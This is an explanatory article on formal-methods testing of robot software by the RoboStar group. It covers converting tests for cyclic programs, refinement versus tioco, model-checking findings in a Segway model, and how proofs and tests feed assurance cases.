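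The group's other route uses RT-Tester, an established testing tool based on Jan Peleska's work. Cavalcanti (2023) sets out the plan in *Software Engineering for Robotics*, a talk given in Peleska's honour. Mutating the RoboChart model produces the tests, which become test procedures for RT-Tester. The RoboSim model provides simulation code that does not depend on a particular simulator and an interface to RT-Tester, which runs the procedures against the simulation and writes a report. Cavalcanti, Miyazawa and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing RoboStar and RT-Tester Together*, describe this as a "current effort" and expect RT-Tester's ready-made testing commands to make the tests easier to write. In 2026, Cavalcanti and Hierons were still planning to add their conversion method to this framework.

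#### Looking inside the simulation

Programmers can also deal with cyclic programs by changing the simulation instead of the tests. They can *instrument* it, adding code that reports what happens inside. Cavalcanti and Hierons describe a wrapper that hides the reading of sensors and the writing to motors, so the simulation looks like reactive software from outside. The tester can then see whether the software has accepted an input and can use the original RoboChart tests. For the ranger, this would make the deadline test usable again, because the wrapper would show that the software had accepted the obstacle report and then let time pass.

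When the 2026 paper was written, work was under way to add this code to ROS simulations automatically and to generate the tests themselves as ROS code.

They consider instrumentation unsuitable for software that runs on the finished robot. The added code takes time to run, so it can change the timing that the tests are meant to check. In 2023, Cavalcanti and Hierons gave two further objections: someone has to adapt the instrumentation to each application, and it doesn't remove the useless tests that their four conditions identify. Conversion leaves the program unchanged, so it is the better candidate for deployed code, but it doesn't show which inputs the software uses.

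### From the simulator to the robot

Converted tests could also apply to the control software on a real robot, because RoboSim can describe any cyclic program. The group keeps the control software separate from the simulated robot and surroundings, so developers can reuse the control code on the real robot. A tutorial, *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, describes how to go from a RoboSim model to a safety function on a robot, though part of the automation is still under development.

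RoboSim requires all parts of a model to share one period, but a real robot might read its camera less often than its wheel sensors. Cavalcanti and Hierons suggest testing components with different periods separately and leave models with several periods to future work.

A robot may misbehave even if its control software passes its tests on the robot's own computer, because a motor may respond too slowly or a sensor may report an obstacle too late. In her 2023 talk, Cavalcanti outlined a way to test with the physical robot in the loop, which she listed as current work. It requires the software's forbidden traces, and the software must already have passed the tests built from them. A failure on the robot is then more likely to come from the hardware, or from how the software and hardware work together, than from a known fault in the control logic.

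The method replaces the software's events with physical quantities. An obstacle report might become the changing signal of an infrared sensor as the ranger approaches a wall, and a call to move might become the speed of the wheels. A test then consists of *trajectories* and a verdict that depends on time. The trajectories give the value of each sensor input and actuator output over time, and the tester samples them at fixed intervals to run the test.

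Producing the trajectories requires a model of the robot's body as well as its software. The group has extended RoboSim for this purpose with block diagrams of physical robots, which Alvaro Miyazawa presented at a conference in October 2025, according to RoboStar. Testing quantities instead of events also requires tolerances. In the discrete theory, a call to stop either happens or does not, but a wheel slows down gradually, so the tester has to decide how slow counts as stopped and how soon the wheel must reach that speed. Cavalcanti's outline does not set these tolerances.

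### Generated tests and executed tests

RoboTest's stated goal goes beyond what the group has shown in these papers. RoboStar says a tester should be able to generate tests and run them on a choice of simulators at the push of a button, and then produce tests for the deployed robot. The University of Sheffield's *About the project* also lists converting simulation tests for real robots as an aim.

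Cavalcanti and Hierons call their approach "a significant advancement in the current testing practices" of robotics. They support this with definitions, algorithms and proofs, but report no experiment on a simulation or a robot. They acknowledge that substantial case studies are needed, as they did in their 2023 paper. RoboStar's report on the Segway presents the 93 tests as traces generated from mutants, not as results of test runs.

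This work therefore includes no figures for the faults that converted tests find in a running simulation, how many mutation traces meet the four conditions, or how often a failure is a false alarm. The Segway would be a good place to start, since the group already has the traces and a physical robot with its own C++ code. Running the tests first on a simulation and then on the robot would also show whether a test that passes on one can fail on the other.

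## What do proof and testing each add to an assurance case?

An *assurance case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a particular use in a particular environment. Yan, Foster and Habli give much the same definition in *Assurance Case Process of RoboChart Supported by Formal Verification*. Safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, commonly require one.

The argument starts with a broad claim and splits it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the broad claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. This is supported by the claim that the designers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard, which in turn splits into claims about single hazards. The case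 also records assumptions, such as that the designers have identified all the hazards. Neither proof nor testing of the software can establish that assumption, because people only check for hazards they have thought of.

### From requirement to robot

Evidence from RoboChart enters an assurance case near the bottom, where the claims concern software. In *RoboStar technology*, Cavalcanti and colleagues set out a path from a design model through simulation to a working robot. Each link in that path needs its own evidence and leaves something assumed:

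| Link | Evidence | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The formal property expresses the requirement | An engineer's translation and review | The requirement is the right one |
| The RoboChart model has the property | Model checking or theorem proving | The numbers used in the check represent the real ones |
| The RoboSim model conforms to the RoboChart model | Automatic generation or a refinement proof | No event occurs between two readings of the inputs |
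| The simulation conforms to the models | Tests built from forbidden traces | The untested traces hide no fault, and the simulated world resembles the real one |
| The deployed software conforms to the models | Tests on the robot | The untested traces hide no fault, and the hardware and surroundings are as the designers expected |

RoboTool can generate the RoboSim model from the RoboChart model in a way that guarantees the two are consistent, given the assumption about timing. Cavalcanti and colleagues point out that when the simulated robot misbehaves, the developer therefore knows the design is at fault, not the coding of the simulation.

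A few simulation runs may also show that a property is false, which saves the effort of trying to prove it. If the runs suggest that the property is true, a proof can confirm it for every behaviour of the model.

In tests on the real robot, the tester typically sets only the robot's initial state, often cannot control all of its surroundings, and sees less of what the software is doing than in simulation. The planned conversion of simulation tests into robot tests would help, because if a test passes in the simulator and its counterpart fails on the robot, the tester learns something about both.

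### One meaning of "correct"

Proofs and tests can support the same argument only if their definitions of correctness agree. Baxter and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for developers and testers to use unrelated definitions. If developers proved that their software refines the design, and testers then failed it under a different definition, nobody could tell whether the failure showed a mistake. If both groups use refinement, software proved correct passes its tests, and a failed test shows a mistake in development. (For cyclic software, this also requires removing the unsound tests.) In her 2023 talk, Cavalcanti traced this idea back to her early work on testing with CSP.

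Testers of timed systems often use a different relation, called *tioco*. It restricts what the software may do after any sequence of events that the model allows. Baxter and colleagues use a version by Schmaltz and Tretmans, in which software Q conforms to a model P if

out(Q after σ) ⊆ out(P after σ) for every trace σ of P.

Here *out* includes the possible outputs, the passing of time, and *quiescence*, a state in which the system produces no output until it receives an input. The traces also record quiescence.

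Refinement and tioco differ in how they treat inputs that the model leaves out. For example, the ranger's model accepts no obstacle report during the first time unit. If the software accepts one in that time, tioco allows any behaviour afterwards, but under refinement accepting the report is itself a fault, even if the software ignores it.

Baxter and colleagues proved three results about software that accepts every input at all times, the only kind for which tioco is defined. Their version of refinement compares refusals as well as traces.

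- If the software refines the model, it also conforms under tioco.
- Software can conform under tioco without refining the model.
- If the model accepts every input too, the two relations are equivalent.

Baxter and colleagues illustrate the second result with a model that does nothing and does not even let time pass. They compare it with software that must receive an input immediately and then produces an output. Before the input, the software also produces nothing and lets no time pass, so it breaks no rule of tioco. After the input, tioco places no limits on the software, because no trace of the model contains that input. The software therefore conforms, although it does something the model never does. They argue that one would naturally expect to call it faulty.

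Given these results, a failed test based on tioco is always evidence against refinement in an assurance case. Passing, even on every possible test, establishes refinement only if the model accepts every input.

### What model checking found in the Segway

Baxter and Cavalcanti used FDR to check their Segway model before they generated tests from it. They first checked standard properties, such as whether the software could get stuck, then how the motor speeds depend on the sensor readings, and finally the order and timing of events. By checking the order of events, they found that the connections for the left and right wheel speeds were swapped.

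The checks on the motor speeds could not have exposed this mistake because the software adds the two wheel speeds before it calculates a correction, so swapping them doesn't change the result. The mistake was also in the diagram, not in the robot's existing code.

In an earlier check, FDR had reported a division by zero in a calculation that divided by the time between updates. That time was never zero when the whole model ran, and the false alarm came from the way RoboTool translated the diagram into CSP, which the group has since corrected. But when Baxter and Cavalcanti went back to the C++ code to see how it avoided the problem, they found that its calculations did not take the time as an input, so their model was wrong about the code. Proving more properties of the model would not have shown this, because the proofs involve only the model.

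#### Coarse angles and small numbers

Model checking the Segway was feasible only with much simpler numbers. Baxter and Cavalcanti divided the circle into 24 steps of 15 degrees, so the 30-degree tilt at which the motors switch off became 2. All numbers had to lie between −4 and 4. A startup delay of 1,500 milliseconds became two time units, and the speed correction ran on every fourth pass through the loop instead of every tenth. They tried only the values 0, 1 and 2 for the constants that scale the corrections, because they thought it unlikely that the behaviour would change at 3.

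The small range also distorts the arithmetic, because the model replaces any result outside the range with the nearest permitted value. Suppose the angle and speed corrections total 3 and the rotation correction is 2. The left motor speed should be 3 − 2 = 1 and the right should be 3 + 2 = 5, a difference of 4. In the model the right speed becomes 4, so the difference is 3. Baxter and Cavalcanti wanted to check that this difference is always proportional to the robot's measured rotation, but they left the property unchecked because of this problem.

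They concluded that theorem proving is likely to work better for complex calculations. A theorem prover can establish a property for all values without checking each one. Yan and colleagues used one, Isabelle, to prove that the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle never gets stuck. The monitor's model contains real numbers, which FDR could not handle directly.

A proof with realistic numbers would still cover only the Segway's software. The model leaves out the robot's body and treats the filtering of sensor readings as part of the platform. The properties that Baxter and Cavalcanti checked do not include the robot staying upright.

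### Tests inherit the model's mistakes

Baxter and Cavalcanti corrected the swapped connections in the model before they generated tests from it. Otherwise, the model would have required the software to read the right wheel speed first, and correct software would have failed a test built from the forbidden trace in which it reads the left one first. The theorem that the tests are sound guarantees only that they agree with the model.

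A mistake in the model can also hide a fault. Suppose the ranger's designers forget to set a deadline for stopping. The model then allows the ranger to stop late, and so does any code generated from it. A late stop is not a forbidden trace, so no test checks for it. A proof can reveal the omission, but only if someone has separately specified that the ranger must stop in time.

Model checking with FDR covers every behaviour of the Segway model, including very long runs, but only with simplified numbers. The 93 Segway tests can run on the robot's own code, but they cover few behaviours, and passing them proves nothing about the traces they leave out, even if the model is correct. An assurance case can use the proof to support claims about the design, and the tests to look for places where the robot departs from it.

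### The group's assurance cases so far

Yan, Cavalcanti, Baxter and colleagues have built tools that automatically add proof results to an assurance case. An engineer first writes each requirement in a fixed English pattern, using a commercial program called Kapture. The tools turn the requirement into a formal property and check it with FDR, Isabelle or the probabilistic model checker PRISM, whichever is suitable. They then attach the result to the matching claim, whether the check succeeded or failed. When the model changes, running the process again replaces the old evidence.

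Writing a requirement in the fixed pattern takes an engineer five to ten minutes. The automatic steps take less than a second, not counting the check itself. Yan and colleagues suggest that large language models might help translate requirements from ordinary English.

They tried the process on four robots, with 12 formal properties in all. These were small examples, and the largest model had 25 states and 35 transitions.

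One was a robot that delivers mail between eight offices and recharges at a station. The main requirement is that it delivers the mail. Three claims about its battery and movement support this requirement:

- For each office, the probability that the robot runs out of power there is below 0.5.
- On average, it makes more than eight moves before it runs out of power.
- There is at least one possible course of events in which it does not get stuck.

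PRISM confirmed the first claim for each of the eight offices, using a model with 643,972 states. All three claims could still be true of a robot that often fails to deliver the mail, because the last requires only that one possible sequence of events goes well. The proofs are exact, but people must judge whether the claims are enough to support the main requirement.

Another example was the controller of a painting robot that charges paint with high voltage, which can cause sparks and start a fire. One requirement is that the software sets the target voltage to zero when the power supply is switched off. The formal property is that, after the report that the power is off, nothing except a repeat of that report may happen until the target is zero. Software that halts after the report also satisfies this property, because the check compares traces without time. Yan and colleagues acknowledge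 that such properties do not force the required event to happen, and they offer a pattern with a deadline, which is better when the software has to act. A deadline would also give testers a forbidden trace to try on the real controller.

#### Where the generated tests would fit

All the evidence in these four examples comes from proofs about models. Yan and colleagues' structure allows claims supported by testing, but they leave testing and simulation to future work. They also start from partly written assurance cases and fill in only the lower-level claims about software, assuming that the requirements and models are valid. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) likewise uses FDR and PRISM with RoboChart to produce evidence for an assurance case, in an illustrative scenario of radiation inspection at a nuclear site. A complete assurance case that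 includes the generated tests is still an aim.

Cavalcanti has stated this aim publicly several times. On the RoboStar website, she says models should drive "simulation, testing, deployment, and provision of evidence of quality". In her 2023 talk, she listed "evidence of properties" among the products of the group's models, alongside simulations, code, tests and proofs. Baxter and colleagues present their shared definition of correctness as a step towards this aim, because it allows evidence from proofs and tests to be collected and compared meaningfully. However, Cavalcanti and colleagues write in *RoboStar technology* that full verification of robot software is beyond the state of the art.

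The group also wants to keep assurance cases up to date for robots that change their own behaviour. Yan and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by the European project RoboSAPIENS, suggest that such a robot could rerun the proofs before it changes its software. It would reject a change that compromised safety, and otherwise update the assurance case and make the change.

Their example is a robot that unscrews laptop screens and adapts when it finds a new type of screw. They chose four properties of the software that manages this adaptation for FDR to check. One part must supply the stored camera image when another part requests it. The part that plans the adaptation must be able to reach its planning step, and it must never get stuck or run forever on internal steps. None of the four properties covers whether the robot identifies a screw correctly or whether the new plan is safe.
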